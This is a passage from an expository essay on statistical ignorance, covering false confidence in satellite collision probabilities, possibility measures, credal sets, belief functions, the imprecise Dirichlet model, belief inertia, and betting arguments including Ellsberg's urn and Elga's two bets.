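| 160R | 0.00002 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |

As the data get worse, the Bayesian probability rises and then falls, so good tracking at 1.6R and poor tracking at 20R give similar numbers. The possibility of a collision keeps rising, and belief in a safe pass falls towards zero. Belief in a collision is zero in every row because the estimated outcome is a miss. In the last row, belief in either outcome is almost zero, which a single probability cannot represent.

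The possibility of "A or B" is the larger of the two possibilities instead of their sum. Combining many weakly supported claims therefore does not by itself create strong support, which prevents what Norton calls the inductive disjunctive fallacy. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, apply the method to a coin that lands heads ten times in ten tosses. The claim that its chance of heads is between 0.7 and 0.9 has a possibility of 0.42 and a belief of zero, whereas a flat prior would give it a probability of 0.29. Their estimate of the chance of heads lies between the 0.917 from the flat prior and the 0.955 from the Jeffreys prior.

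The method has drawbacks of its own. π(θ) depends on data that might have occurred but did not, so the answer can change with the plan for when to stop tossing, as it does with the Jeffreys prior. Martin defends this as necessary for reliability. The basic version also assumes that nothing is known beforehand, which Martin admits is rare in practice. According to *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models* (2026), anyone who wants guarantees for every possible claim, rather than a limited set, has to give up additive probabilities.

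### Contrived claims and natural ones

One objection is that nobody cares whether a coin's chance of heads lies outside the interval from 0.498 to 0.502. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, concedes that the existence of such claims is in a sense "obvious" and that this is partly why most statisticians have not taken the theorem very seriously. Balch and his coauthors reply that "the satellites will not collide" was not contrived to discredit Bayesian methods, since satellite operators have to assess that claim as part of their job and cannot replace it with an easier one.

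Martin's 2024 paper identifies one class of affected claims, those stating that the truth lies outside a convex region such as a disc. If the data follow a bell curve of known width, the prior is flat, and the truth lies on the region's edge, the posterior tends to give such a claim too much probability. In one example, two unknown quantities define a point at a distance of exactly 1 from zero, and each measurement has a standard error of 1. The posterior probability that the distance is greater than 1 is then above 0.6, whatever the data. One-sided claims, such as the claim that a single quantity or a weighted sum of several exceeds some value, don't have this problem in this setting, but claims that a quantity lies outside an interval do, even when there is only one unknown.

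Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, likewise found that the more extreme cases involve reducing several unknowns to one by a nonlinear formula. Martin's review gives the everyday example of fitting a straight line to 25 noisy points. The true line crosses zero at −3, but the posterior from a standard default prior often gives high probability to a crossing above −1. The crossing point is a ratio of two unknowns, and the slope here is so small that the data hardly determine its sign.

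For the satellites, much of the trouble comes from using a flat prior on position to answer a question about distance. Because area grows with the square of the radius, a distance between 10R and 11R is 21 times as probable under that prior as one below R. A prior that is flat on distance gives a collision probability of 0.008 when the estimated miss distance is zero and σ is 100R. This is 160 times the usual figure, though the probability still falls towards zero as σ grows. But there is little reason to believe this prior, since it implies that objects in orbit tend to pass unusually close to each other.

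### When the low probability is correct

Bayesians can reply that a low probability of collision is correct if the prior is right. Suppose true relative positions are spread evenly over an area much wider than the tracking error. Among a million passes with σ = 100R and an estimated miss distance of zero, about 50 will end in a collision. The calculation gives every one of the million passes a 99.995% probability of safety, including those 50. Similarly, before the draw, the eventual winner of a large lottery is right to be almost certain of losing.

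The validity criterion concerns how often a method reports high confidence in safety when a collision is coming, whereas the Bayesian probability measures how often a collision is coming when the data look like this. An operator has reason to care about both.

Balch and his coauthors accept that an analysis could control the rate of collisions if its prior were based on the actual frequencies of satellite positions. They doubt that anyone will have such a prior soon, and think it is unclear how to derive one from the overall collision rate. This is similar to the example of the two untossed coins, where testing supported a flat prior for one coin's source, but the same prior was a guess for the other's. For satellites, an even spread over a small area is a reasonable guess because nothing steers most unrelated objects towards the same point or away from it, but it is less reasonable for satellites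 that share an orbit.

A realistic prior would also stop the probability from falling to zero. Suppose relative positions follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1,000R, which makes the underlying rate of collisions 5 in 10 million. If σ is 10,000R and the estimated miss distance is zero, this prior gives a collision probability of about 5 in 10 million, while the flat prior gives 5 in a billion. With a proper prior, useless data leave the probability at the underlying rate, as they should.

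Others would blame the decision rule. A Bayesian can move the satellite even when the probability of safety is 99.995%, and doing so is worthwhile if a collision would cost more than 20,000 times as much as a manoeuvre. Poor tracking also makes another observation more valuable, for the same reason that a toss is most valuable when the coin has never been tossed. Balch and his coauthors themselves recommend gathering more data when there is time. These replies answer the charge that the Bayesian calculation is irrational, but they do not guarantee how many collisions will actually occur if the prior is wrong.

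### Confidence distributions

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, agree that the usual calculation is misleading but think an additive distribution can still work. A confidence distribution looks like a posterior but uses no prior. By definition, its one-sided intervals contain the true value at a rate exactly equal to their stated confidence. To get one for the distance between the satellites, they start from how the observed distance varies between samples, instead of converting a distribution for position.

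In their example, the combined radius is 2 and the true miss distance is 1.99, so the objects will collide. σ is 2.5. If the observed distance is 5, the flat-prior posterior puts 90% of its probability between 2.01 and 9.57, which narrowly excludes the true distance, and gives a collision a probability slightly below 5%. The confidence distribution gives a 90% interval from 0 to 8.63 and 22% confidence in a collision. In repeated samples, the confidence distribution wrongly gives more than 95% confidence in a safe pass only about 5% of the time, however noisy the data.

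Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021, *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*) reply that the theorem also covers confidence distributions, because they are additive. If the true distance is 2, the confidence distribution tends to give high confidence to the false claim that the distance is either below 1.5 or above 2.5. They propose converting the confidence distribution into a possibility measure, which keeps the usual intervals but gives this false claim little belief. They also admit that satellite operators care only about a one-sided claim, that the distance is below the combined radius. Cunen and colleagues have a workable solution for that claim, although each new question would need a new derivation.

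### How satellite operators decide

In the 2019 conference paper *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, NASA analysts Hejduk, Snow and Newman defend acting only on clear evidence of danger. They agree that a low collision probability from poor data does not show that a satellite is safe. They compare it to knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large car park, which makes it unlikely that they are side by side but gives no evidence that they are far apart. When the probability is below the usual threshold of 0.0001 and the data are poor, they draw "no conclusion" and do not require a manoeuvre.

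One reason is that manoeuvres carry risks, such as a stuck thruster, and interrupt scientific work. Another is that operators already accept far more danger from debris they cannot see. The analysts estimated that about 500,000 pieces were at least 1 cm across, large enough to end most missions, while the catalogue held about 22,000 objects. Operators therefore could not detect about 95% of potential collisions.

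They also tested two more cautious rules on about 11,000 passes involving 12 NASA spacecraft in 2017 and 2018. The maximum probability method shrinks the assumed tracking error until the probability of collision peaks, then applies the usual threshold to that peak. The ellipse rule requires action whenever the collision zone touches the 95% confidence region for relative position. The table shows how many of the passes with diluted probabilities would require action under each rule.

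| Time before closest approach | Usual probability | Maximum probability | Ellipse rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 33 | 75 | 335 |
| 2 days | 48 | 95 | 364 |
| 3 days | 59 | 111 | 378 |

One day ahead, the ellipse rule would require ten times as many manoeuvres as the usual rule. Hejduk and colleagues considered this unworkable, especially because a new radar was about to add many poorly tracked objects to the catalogue. They recommended using the ordinary probability of collision whether or not poor data had diluted it.

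Balch and his coauthors prefer a related rule, which draws an ellipsoid around each satellite's predicted position and calls for a manoeuvre when the ellipsoids overlap. If the errors follow a bell curve of known size and the ellipsoids extend four standard deviations, the rule would miss at most 0.227% of impending collisions. Few passes are heading for a collision, so the share of all passes that end in one would be much smaller. Balch and his coauthors accept that current tracking may not allow both few collisions and few manoeuvres, but they object that the usual collision probability cannot separate "ambiguity from confirmed safety".

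The probability of collision was still the standard measure in April 2025, though some operators also calculate the maximum probability and compare it with thresholds such as 0.001, 0.0001 or 0.0000001. *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* (Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulini and colleagues, April 2025) compares the probability of collision with a p-value on a NASA set of 76,225 passes. The p-value is small only when the data would be surprising if the objects were going to pass at exactly their combined radius, and the paper proves that it is never lower than the probability of collision. At a threshold of 0.0001, the p-value flags 11,576 passes and the probability of collision flags 315. Raising the p-value's threshold to 0.1 reduces its count to 5,246 but leaves out 79 of those 315. None of the recorded passes ended in a collision, so the data cannot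 show which warnings were worth heeding.

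## Sets of probabilities and belief functions

Martin's possibility measures allow someone to have almost no belief in a collision and almost none in a safe pass. Two older methods, sets of probabilities and belief functions, allow the same for questions of any kind. The first replaces the single probability distribution with a set of distributions. The second gives support to a group of possibilities without dividing it among the members. Both avoid the contradiction between complete ignorance and additivity, but someone who starts with a very wide set of distributions may learn nothing, however much data they collect.

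### Credal sets

Philosophers often compare a credal set, the kind of set that Benétreau-Dupin used to represent ignorance, to a committee whose members each have precise credences. The lower probability of a proposition is the lowest value that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the highest. Since each member's credences in a proposition and its negation sum to 1,

upper probability of A = 1 − lower probability of not-A.

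If the members' credences in rain run from 0.3 to 0.6, their credences in no rain run from 0.4 to 0.7. The lower probabilities, 0.3 and 0.4, add up to 0.7, and the shortfall of 0.3 from 1 measures how far the evidence leaves the question open. Franz Huber, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that this shortfall is always zero for a single probability distribution, as if evidence never left anything open.

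A person with a credal set learns by conditionalizing every member on the evidence. Members that gave the evidence zero probability drop out.

The widest credal set, called vacuous, contains every probability distribution. It gives any proposition that could be true or false a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. In Keynes's example, the probability of "France" ranges from 0 to 1 whether the list has two items or three. Peter Walley, whose 1991 book set out much of the modern theory, proved that the vacuous set is the only coherent state of belief that treats all possibilities alike and is unaffected by splitting or merging them.

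Bradley explains why a set of probabilities can succeed here when a single distribution cannot. If one committee member favours France and another favours Ireland equally strongly, swapping the two names changes each member's opinion but leaves the committee as a whole the same. Bradley calls this weak invariance and considers it the right requirement when people merely lack a reason to treat two things differently. Strong invariance requires every member's opinion to stay the same, which suits a die that people know to be symmetrical. The vacuous set is the only coherent set that is weakly invariant under every transformation of the possibilities.

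### Belief functions

Glenn Shafer published the theory of belief functions in 1976, building on work by the statistician Arthur Dempster. The theory assigns masses, which are non-negative numbers that sum to 1, to sets of possibilities. Each mass represents support for its set as a whole. The belief in a proposition is the total mass of the sets that lie within it, and its plausibility is the total mass of the sets that overlap it. Plausibility therefore equals 1 minus the belief in the negation.

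Suppose exactly one of three suspects, A, B and C, committed a crime. A witness reports seeing somebody tall, which fits A and B but not C. A detective who considers the witness 80% reliable gives a mass of 0.8 to the set {A, B}. The other 0.2 goes to {A, B, C}, because an unreliable report supports nobody in particular. In the table, ranges run from belief to plausibility.

| State of belief | A | A or B | C |
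|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence, uniform prior | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| No evidence, vacuous belief function | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Witness, belief function | 0 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Witness, 0.8 split equally between A and B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

With the uniform prior, a detective who knows nothing is twice as confident in "A or B" as in C. The vacuous belief function gives all its mass to {A, B, C}, so belief in "A or B" and belief in C are both zero. The witness's testimony then raises belief in "A or B" to 0.8 without raising belief in either suspect alone, whereas a probability distribution has to divide the 0.8 between them.

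According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* on theories of imprecise belief, the values of any belief function are also the lower probabilities of some credal set. Here that set contains every distribution that assigns "A or B" a probability of at least 0.8. But the two methods can handle new evidence differently.

Suppose A has a perfect alibi. Dempster's rule for combining evidence removes A from each set and leaves the masses unchanged, so {B} has 0.8 and {B, C} has 0.2. B's guilt now has a belief of 0.8 and a plausibility of 1. Conditionalizing the credal set instead gives B a probability range from 0 to 1, because some of its distributions assigned 0.8 to A and 0.2 to C, and now assign 1 to C. The detective who split the 0.8 equally gives B a probability of 0.67.

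The results differ because each method treats the alibi differently as evidence about the witness. Under Dempster's rule, the alibi is assumed to reveal nothing about the witness, who stays 80% reliable. The detective with the equal split loses confidence in the report, because the alibi rules out one of the two ways the witness could have been right. The credal set allows for every division between A and B, including those on which the alibi completely discredits the witness.

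A clear advantage of Dempster's rule is that the detective can start from complete ignorance and still learn. Combining the vacuous belief function with the witness's evidence gives exactly the values in the table. But somebody has to supply the 0.8, and the rule applies only to independent pieces of evidence.

Dempster's rule can also give startling results when experts disagree. In a case based on an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one expert assigns 0.99 to suspect A and 0.01 to suspect B, and another assigns 0.99 to suspect C and 0.01 to B. The rule discards contradictory combinations and rescales the rest, so it concludes with certainty that B is guilty. Bayes's rule would give the same result with a uniform prior and likelihoods in these proportions, so the problem is mainly that the experts rule suspects out completely.

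### The imprecise Dirichlet model

In 1996 Walley proposed a credal set for counts, the imprecise Dirichlet model, named after the distribution that extends the Beta family to more than two categories. For a coin, it contains every Beta(a, b) prior whose effective sample size, a+b, equals a chosen number s, so the prior mean can be anything between 0 and 1.

If a member's prior mean is t, its predictive probability of heads after h heads in n tosses is (h+st)/(n+s). Letting t run from 0 to 1 gives an interval from

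h/(n+s) to (h+s)/(n+s).

*The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) explains the limits as the frequency of heads after adding s extra tosses to the observed ones, all tails for the lower limit and all heads for the upper.

| Tosses | Flat prior | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 head in 2 | 0.5 | 0.333 to 0.667 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 7 heads in 10 | 0.667 | 0.636 to 0.727 | 0.583 to 0.75 |
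| 10 heads in 10 | 0.917 | 0.909 to 1 | 0.833 to 1 |
| 500 heads in 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.4995 to 0.5005 | 0.499 to 0.501 |

The flat prior gives 0.5 for the next toss in the first, second and last rows, while the intervals differ greatly. Someone who knows nothing about the coin and someone who has weak evidence therefore give different intervals even for the next toss. The width of the interval is s/(n+s), which depends only on the number of tosses, so it tracks the weight of the evidence whichever way the tosses fall. Width does not track the weight of evidence for credal sets in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two reliable witnesses who contradict each other supply a lot of evidence and can still leave a wide interval.

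The model also distinguishes between the two untossed coins, which a single flat prior could not do. For the coin from the tested machine, the credal set contains only the flat prior, so the probability of heads is exactly 0.5. For the coin of unknown origin, the probability ranges from 0 to 1, so nobody has to guess how the unknown machine works. After ten heads each, the probability of heads is 0.917 for the first coin and between 0.833 and 1 for the second.

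Walley's example was a bag of coloured marbles. Someone who doesn't know how many colours it contains draws six marbles, one of which is red. With a flat prior over "red" and "not red", the probability that the next marble is red is 0.25. With a flat prior over four colours it is 0.2, and over ten it is 0.125. The imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2 gives the range 0.125 to 0.375, however many colours are considered.

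Bradley states that this is possible in general, using results by Gert de Cooman, Jasper De Bock and Márcio Diniz. For any fixed limit on s, the model is coherent, and its probabilities do not depend on the order of the observations or on how the categories are named or pooled. Its interval also converges on the true chance as data accumulate. No single probability distribution can have all these properties. If three of ten cubes from van Fraassen's cube factory have edges under 1 cm, the model with s = 2 gives a probability between 0.25 and 0.42 that the next cube will too, whether the categories are ranges of edge length or of face area.

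Dempster had derived the interval for s = 1 differently in the 1960s. In his model of the coin, each toss draws a hidden number uniformly between 0 and 1, and the coin lands heads if that number is below the chance of heads. After h heads in n tosses, the chance of heads must lie above the h lowest hidden numbers and below the others. The n numbers divide the range from 0 to 1 into n+1 gaps, and the next number is equally likely to fall into any of them. The coin lands heads if the number falls into one of h gaps, tails if it falls into one of n−h others, and could land either way if it falls into the gap that contains the chance of heads. Heads therefore has a belief of h/(n+1) and a plausibility of (h+1)/(n+1). *A New Method for Multinomial Inference using Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2024) applies the theory to data with several categories.

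### An opinion that remains

The imprecise Dirichlet model represents near-ignorance, Walley's term for beliefs that are vacuous about some questions but not others. Before a coin is tossed, the model's probability of heads on the first toss ranges from 0 to 1. But Bradley notes that no Beta prior can give a probability above 1/2 to one head and one tail in the first two tosses, because under every prior in the set, the order of the tosses is irrelevant.

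With a fixed s the limit is lower still. A member with prior mean t gives one head and one tail a probability of

2t(1−t) × s/(s+1),

which is highest when t is 1/2. The maximum is 1/3 for s = 2 and 1/4 for s = 1. So a person who has never seen the coin tossed is at least 67% confident that the first two tosses will match if s is 2, and at least 75% confident if s is 1. For a fair coin the right figure is 50%.

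This happens because a small s excludes everyone who thinks coins tend to be roughly fair, such as someone with a Beta(50, 50) prior. The remaining members expect a lopsided coin and disagree only about which side it favours. Like the Jeffreys prior, the model is therefore an odd description of anyone's beliefs about ordinary coins. It works better as a cautious method for analysing counts.

### Belief inertia

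Raising s brings the people who expect fair coins into the set, but also people who hardly respond to evidence. If s has no limit, evidence no longer changes the set's range of probabilities at all, which philosophers call belief inertia.

Suppose one of two hypotheses is true and the evidence is three times as probable under the first. Updating the vacuous set, which contains every credence between 0 and 1, multiplies each member's odds in favour of the first hypothesis by three. The members' odds covered every positive number before the update and still do afterwards, so the range of credences stays at 0 to 1. Evidence changes this range only if it is impossible under one of the hypotheses.

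Walley accepted this result as the natural consequence of starting with no opinions, adding that "one cannot expect such models to be very useful in practical problems". Bradley agrees, and notes that the vacuous set for a coin includes priors on which a head makes tails more likely on the next toss. Someone who cannot exclude such priors has no view about what one toss indicates about the next. Susanna Rinard draws the stronger conclusion that the vacuous set is never a legitimate state of belief.

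The set of all Beta priors is harder to dismiss. Each member learns, and each would eventually find the true chance, yet the set as a whole makes no progress. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the flat prior gives heads 0.5, but someone who started with Beta(7600, 400) gives

(7600 + 500)/(8000 + 1000) = 0.9.

After a million tosses, half of them heads, someone who started with a Beta(7,600, 400) prior would give heads a probability very close to 0.5. Someone whose prior had both parameters a thousand times as large, Beta(7,600,000, 400,000), would give it 0.9 after the same tosses. For any amount of data and any value between 0 and 1, some prior in the set leads to that value as the posterior probability of heads.

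Joyce, who defends credal sets, considered removing members that start out nearly certain of heads or tails. Vallinder (2018), in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, proves that this does not help. If every prior mean must lie between 0.1 and 0.9, the interval after any evidence still includes everything between 0.1 and 0.9. Beta(5100, 900), for which the mean is a permitted 0.85, gives heads a probability of 0.8 after the same 1,000 tosses. Stubborn priors, those with a large a+b, block learning, and limiting the mean does not limit a+b.

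Joyce was willing to accept inertia for a coin about which someone knows nothing: "You cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance." Vallinder replies that, on Joyce's view, inertia affects nearly every belief. Joyce wants a credal set to include every probability function compatible with the evidence, since choosing among them would go beyond it. Before there is any evidence, almost every probability function is compatible. Rules that tie credences to known chances do not narrow the range, because they apply only after someone has learned a chance. Physical symmetries could reveal chances, but only to someone who already trusts a theory on which a coin's shape is relevant and the time of day is not. Credence in that theory starts out just as vacuous.

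Vallinder concludes that a person who follows Joyce's rule has a credence of 0 to 1 in every proposition that the evidence neither proves nor disproves, such as that a friend who loves spicy food will order a particular, extraordinarily hot curry tonight. Vallinder says the argument counts against using credal sets to avoid ever going beyond the evidence, not against credal sets themselves. A person who wants to learn must exclude some priors without evidence against them, much as a person with a single prior does.

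One remedy is to drop members of the set that predict the data very badly. Beta(7600, 400), for example, gave 500 heads in 1,000 tosses a probability of about 10⁻²⁸², compared with 1/1,001 under the flat prior. Dropping such members would restore learning. Vallinder objects that with a fixed threshold, the order in which evidence arrives can affect which members remain, and that a long enough run of evidence can eliminate all of them. Another remedy keeps every member but adjusts its weight as evidence arrives.

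### Choosing s

Bradley's remedy is to limit s, which produces the intervals of the imprecise Dirichlet model. Clinton Castro and Casey Hart had argued that people who want their beliefs to follow from evidence alone cannot do this, because any limit would be arbitrary. Bradley replies that s reflects how cautious a person is about drawing conclusions. Anyone who requires ten heads in ten tosses, for example, to raise the lower probability of heads above some positive number has already limited s.

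*Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences* (Moss, 2020) proposes to solve the problem with requirements on the credal set as a whole. Bradley answers that the coin needs no such requirement, since one can test each member's s separately.

How much the choice of s matters depends on the question. The interval for the probability of heads narrows to a width of 0.1 after nine tosses if s is 1 and after 18 if s is 2. A person who will bet on heads only if its lower probability exceeds 0.6 would bet after seven heads in ten tosses with s = 1, but not with s = 2. If a device has never failed in n trials, the upper probability of failure in the next trial is s/(n+s). After 10,000 trials, that is about 1 in 10,000 with s = 1 and 2 in 10,000 with s = 2. The estimates from the flat and Jeffreys priors also differed by a factor of two, and further successes did not remove that difference.

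A partial argument for s = 1 is that it is the smallest value for which the interval always contains the flat prior's prediction for a coin, whatever the data. The interval also contains the Jeffreys prior's prediction and the observed frequency. But the effective sample sizes of the flat and Jeffreys priors, as Bernard lists them, grow with the number of categories. In the marble example, the flat prior for ten colours gives red a probability of 0.125, which is below the interval for s = 1 and at the lower limit of the interval for s = 2. With 20 colours it gives 0.077, which is outside both intervals.

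Complete ignorance therefore gives no reason to choose one s over another, just as it gives no reason to choose one prior over another. But the choice of s does less harm, because a person who has seen no tosses gives heads the range from 0 to 1 whatever s is, and s affects only how quickly that range shrinks.

### Observations with errors

Limiting s is enough only if the observations are perfect. In *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009) study variables that can be observed only through an unreliable sign, such as a disease observed through a medical test. They prove that if every possible value of the unknown chances gives the data a positive probability, whatever was vacuous before the data remains vacuous afterwards. This holds however small the chance of error is, as long as it isn't zero.

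Suppose we want to estimate what share of a population has a disease, using a test that is wrong 1% of the time for sick and healthy people alike. Ten people take it, and five test negative. If practically everyone were ill, all five negative results would have to be errors, so the data would be about ten million times less probable than if half the population were ill. But a near-ignorant set of priors includes one that gives odds of a billion to one that practically everyone is ill. Under that prior, the odds after the ten tests are still about 100 to 1. More tests would outweigh it, but the set also contains even more extreme priors, and others that favour practically everyone being healthy just as strongly. The probability that the next person is ill therefore still ranges from 0 to 1.

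With a perfect test, a negative result would be impossible if everyone were ill, so a single one forces the extreme priors to move. Piatti and colleagues show that, in the imprecise Dirichlet model, the upper probability of illness drops below 1 only after a result that an ill person could never produce, and the lower probability rises above 0 only after a result that a healthy person could never produce. A test with false negatives but no false positives can therefore raise the lower probability, but the upper probability stays at 1.

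The result also applies to coins. If the person recording the tosses makes a mistake once in a million, and the model accounts for this, the interval after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses widens from 0.499 to 0.501 to the full range of 0 to 1. With a single flat prior, such a rare error would make almost no difference. Piatti and colleagues regard their theorem as strong evidence against using near-ignorance in real statistical problems, since hardly any observation is free of error.

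Piatti and colleagues also acknowledge that the imprecise Dirichlet model has given useful results in several applications. Its users treat the observations as perfect, which Piatti and colleagues consider hard to justify in theory, and they leave this conflict as an open problem. Their preliminary experiments suggest that learning becomes possible again if one removes priors that are too close to certainty, although the same restriction on prior means failed to help with the set of all Beta priors. Learning from imperfect observations thus requires limiting both how strongly the priors resist the data and how extreme they are, and giving up the initial range of 0 to 1 that made the set seem to represent ignorance.

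### Norton's objection

Norton objects that a set of additive measures only simulates a non-additive logic. Each measure still divides a total credence of 1 among the possibilities, and ignorance appears only when someone compares the measures. His two code books with opposite meanings illustrate the difference. Swapping each proposition with its negation does not change his own ignorance state, because that state gives every uncertain proposition the same value. But if a probability distribution gives each of the three suspects 1/3, the swap gives each of them 2/3. The swapped values sum to 2 for any distribution over the three suspects, so no member of the vacuous set remains a probability distribution. Only the lower and upper probabilities of uncertain propositions stay the same.

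Norton is right that a credal set keeps some of the structure of probability, but this structure is useful. In the vacuous set, the probabilities of "A" and "A or B" both range from 0 to 1, but in every member "A or B" is at least as probable as "A". Someone who can win the same prize by betting on either therefore has a reason to choose "A or B". Norton's single value for ignorance could not supply this reason.

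## The case for a single probability from betting and decision

Defenders of ordinary Bayesianism argue that people must act however little they know, and that acting well requires a single probability. For example, a satellite operator has to either move the satellite or leave it alone, and knowing only that the collision probability is somewhere between 0 and 1 gives no reason to prefer either option.

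### De Finetti's sure loss

De Finetti's argument for additivity uses bets. He measured a person's credence in an event by the price at which they would be willing to either buy or sell a ticket that pays out if the event happens, with an opponent choosing whether they buy or sell. If the ticket pays $100 when a coin lands heads and nothing otherwise, a price of $30 means a credence of 0.3 in heads.

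Suppose someone who knows nothing about the coin expresses this with a credence of 0.3 in heads and 0.3 in tails. The opponent buys a $100 ticket on each outcome from them, for a total of $60. One ticket must win, so the person pays out $100 and loses $40 however the coin lands. If the credences were both 0.6, the opponent would instead sell them the two tickets for $120, and they would lose $20. The person can avoid a sure loss only if the two prices add up to $100.

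Norton's single value for ignorance also leads to a certain loss if someone uses it as a price. Suppose tickets on "Ireland", "Great Britain" and "Ireland or Great Britain" all cost $40. The opponent sells the person the first two for $80 and buys the third for $40. The payouts cancel wherever the man comes from, so the person loses $40. Norton can answer that his value need not be a number and does not determine a price.

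If a person's betting prices obey the rules of probability, they never lead to a sure loss. Each bet has an expected gain of zero by the person's own credences, so any combination of bets does too. A combination that lost money in every case would have a negative expected gain.

### Separate prices for buying and selling

De Finetti's argument assumes that the person must take one side of every bet. Walley dropped this assumption. In his theory, the lower probability of heads gives the highest price at which someone will buy the ticket, and the upper probability gives the lowest price at which they will sell it. At prices in between, they may do neither.

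Suppose one ticket pays $100 if a coin lands heads and another pays $100 if it lands tails. Someone whose probabilities for heads and for tails both run from 0.3 to 0.7 will buy either ticket for up to $30 and sell either for $70 or more. An opponent who sells them both tickets gets at most $60 and pays out $100, while one who buys both pays at least $140 and gets back $100. Nobody can exploit this person, even though their credences are not additive. Having separate buying and selling prices doesn't guarantee this, since someone willing to pay $60 for each ticket would still lose $20. Walley's rules forbid such prices, and he proved that the prices his rules allow are exactly those that come from a credal set.

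Defenders of single probabilities can reply that people often cannot avoid betting. A doctor, for example, must either prescribe a drug or withhold it. But having to choose between options does not mean judging them equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Mark Kaplan, who distinguishes indifference, a judgement that two options are equally good, from indecision, which involves no such judgement.

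A small improvement to one option can distinguish indifference from indecision. Someone choosing between $50 in cash and the ticket on heads, worth between $30 and $70 to them, might be in either state. If they are indifferent, they will take the cash once it rises to $51, but if they are undecided, they may remain so because $51 is still well inside the range. Choices can therefore provide evidence of indecision, although a single forced choice cannot.

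### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices that many people find natural and that no single probability can explain. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble, and each bet pays the same prize.

| Bet | Wins on | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 |
| II | Blue | 0 to 2/3 |
| III | Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
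| IV | Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III. Let r, b and y be the probabilities they assign to the three colours. If they want the best chance of winning, the first preference requires r > b. The second requires b + y > r + y, so b > r. No probabilities satisfy both. How much they value the prize makes no difference, because every bet has the same prize.

A credal set can explain the pattern if people follow the maximin rule, which chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Bet I has a 1/3 chance of winning, while the chance for II could be as low as zero. Bet IV has a 2/3 chance, while the chance for III could be as low as 1/3. The philosopher Katie Steele adds that this explanation requires beliefs that are actually imprecise. If people had a definite probability for blue and merely found it hard to identify by introspection, their choices would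 still have to fit some single probability, and no single probability fits them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many experimental subjects, though by no means all, make these choices. It also reports that some experiments, including one by Ken Binmore and colleagues in 2012, suggest the pattern is rarer than usually assumed. Even if the pattern were very common, that would not show it is rational.

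Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that the choices come from misapplying a sensible habit. People who offer bets in everyday life often know something the other person doesn't, or can influence the odds. An opponent who could fill the urn after hearing the bet would put in few blue marbles against bet II and few yellow ones against bet III, so avoiding both would be wise. In an honest experiment, nobody can do this. On this reading, people reason with ordinary probabilities but mistakenly treat the experiment as a game against such an opponent.

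The decision theorist Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1961 that a bettor can remove the uncertainty about blue and yellow by tossing a fair coin to decide which of them to bet on. The probability of winning is then half of b plus half of y, which is 1/3 whatever the mix of blue and yellow in the urn. Someone free to toss the coin has little reason to pay extra for a bet on red.

Paying extra for the preferred bets can produce a certain loss. Suppose one draw settles both choices and the prize is $100. Bets II and III together pay exactly $100 whichever marble is drawn, and so do I and IV. Someone who starts with II and III and pays $1 for each preferred swap ends up with the same $100 payout, less the $2 they spent. They would see this if they considered the two swaps together, but each looks worthwhile alone.

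### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, bases a general objection to imprecise credences on this kind of failure. He imagines someone who is offered two bets in quick succession on the same proposition, such as rain tomorrow. The person knows in advance that both offers are coming, cares only about money and learns nothing about the weather between them.

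| Bet | If it rains | If it stays dry | Favourable if the credence in rain is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lose $10 | Win $15 | Below 0.6 |
| B | Win $15 | Lose $10 | Above 0.4 |

Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of $5. Bet A has a positive expected gain for any credence in rain below 0.6, and bet B for any credence above 0.4, so anyone with a single credence will accept at least one. But if someone's credence ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected gain ranges from −$5 to $12.50 for bet A and from −$7.50 to $10 for bet B. Because each range includes both losses and gains, the person may refuse one bet and then the other, giving up the guaranteed $5. The maximin rule, applied to each bet separately, even requires refusing both.

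Elga considers several ways to keep the person from refusing both bets. The person could bet as if the probability were 0.45, the midpoint of the interval, and would then accept both. But the person would also value a ticket paying $100 for rain at exactly $45, which is as precise as the credence the evidence supposedly could not justify. Alternatively, refusing bet A could narrow the interval to between 0.6 and 0.8, which would make bet B attractive. Elga objects that refusing a bet is no evidence about the weather. By the same rule, putting on a raincoat would make people more confident of rain.

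The most promising remedy is for a person who refuses A to plan to accept B, and then to do so. Elga imagines Sally, who cares only about money and is deciding whether to accept bet B. Refusing B has the same consequences whether she has just refused A or never heard of A. Elga concludes that rationality cannot require her to accept B in the first case and leave it optional in the second.

Some defenders of imprecise credences accept that a rational person may refuse both bets. Isaac Levi thought a person need not judge two separate decisions by the same member of the credal set. Elga finds this implausible but admits he has "no additional arguments" against it. Bradley and Steele replied in 2014 that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong. Others argue for following plans because people who stick to them end up better off.

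That last reply is a good one. If Sally were offered both bets together, no rule discussed here, including maximin, would let her refuse both, since accepting both is $5 better under every member of her credal set. She misses out on the $5 only because she decides on the bets one at a time, even though she knew the second was coming. Still, anyone who gives this reply must explain why a past decision should bind her, and a single credence avoids the problem without that explanation.

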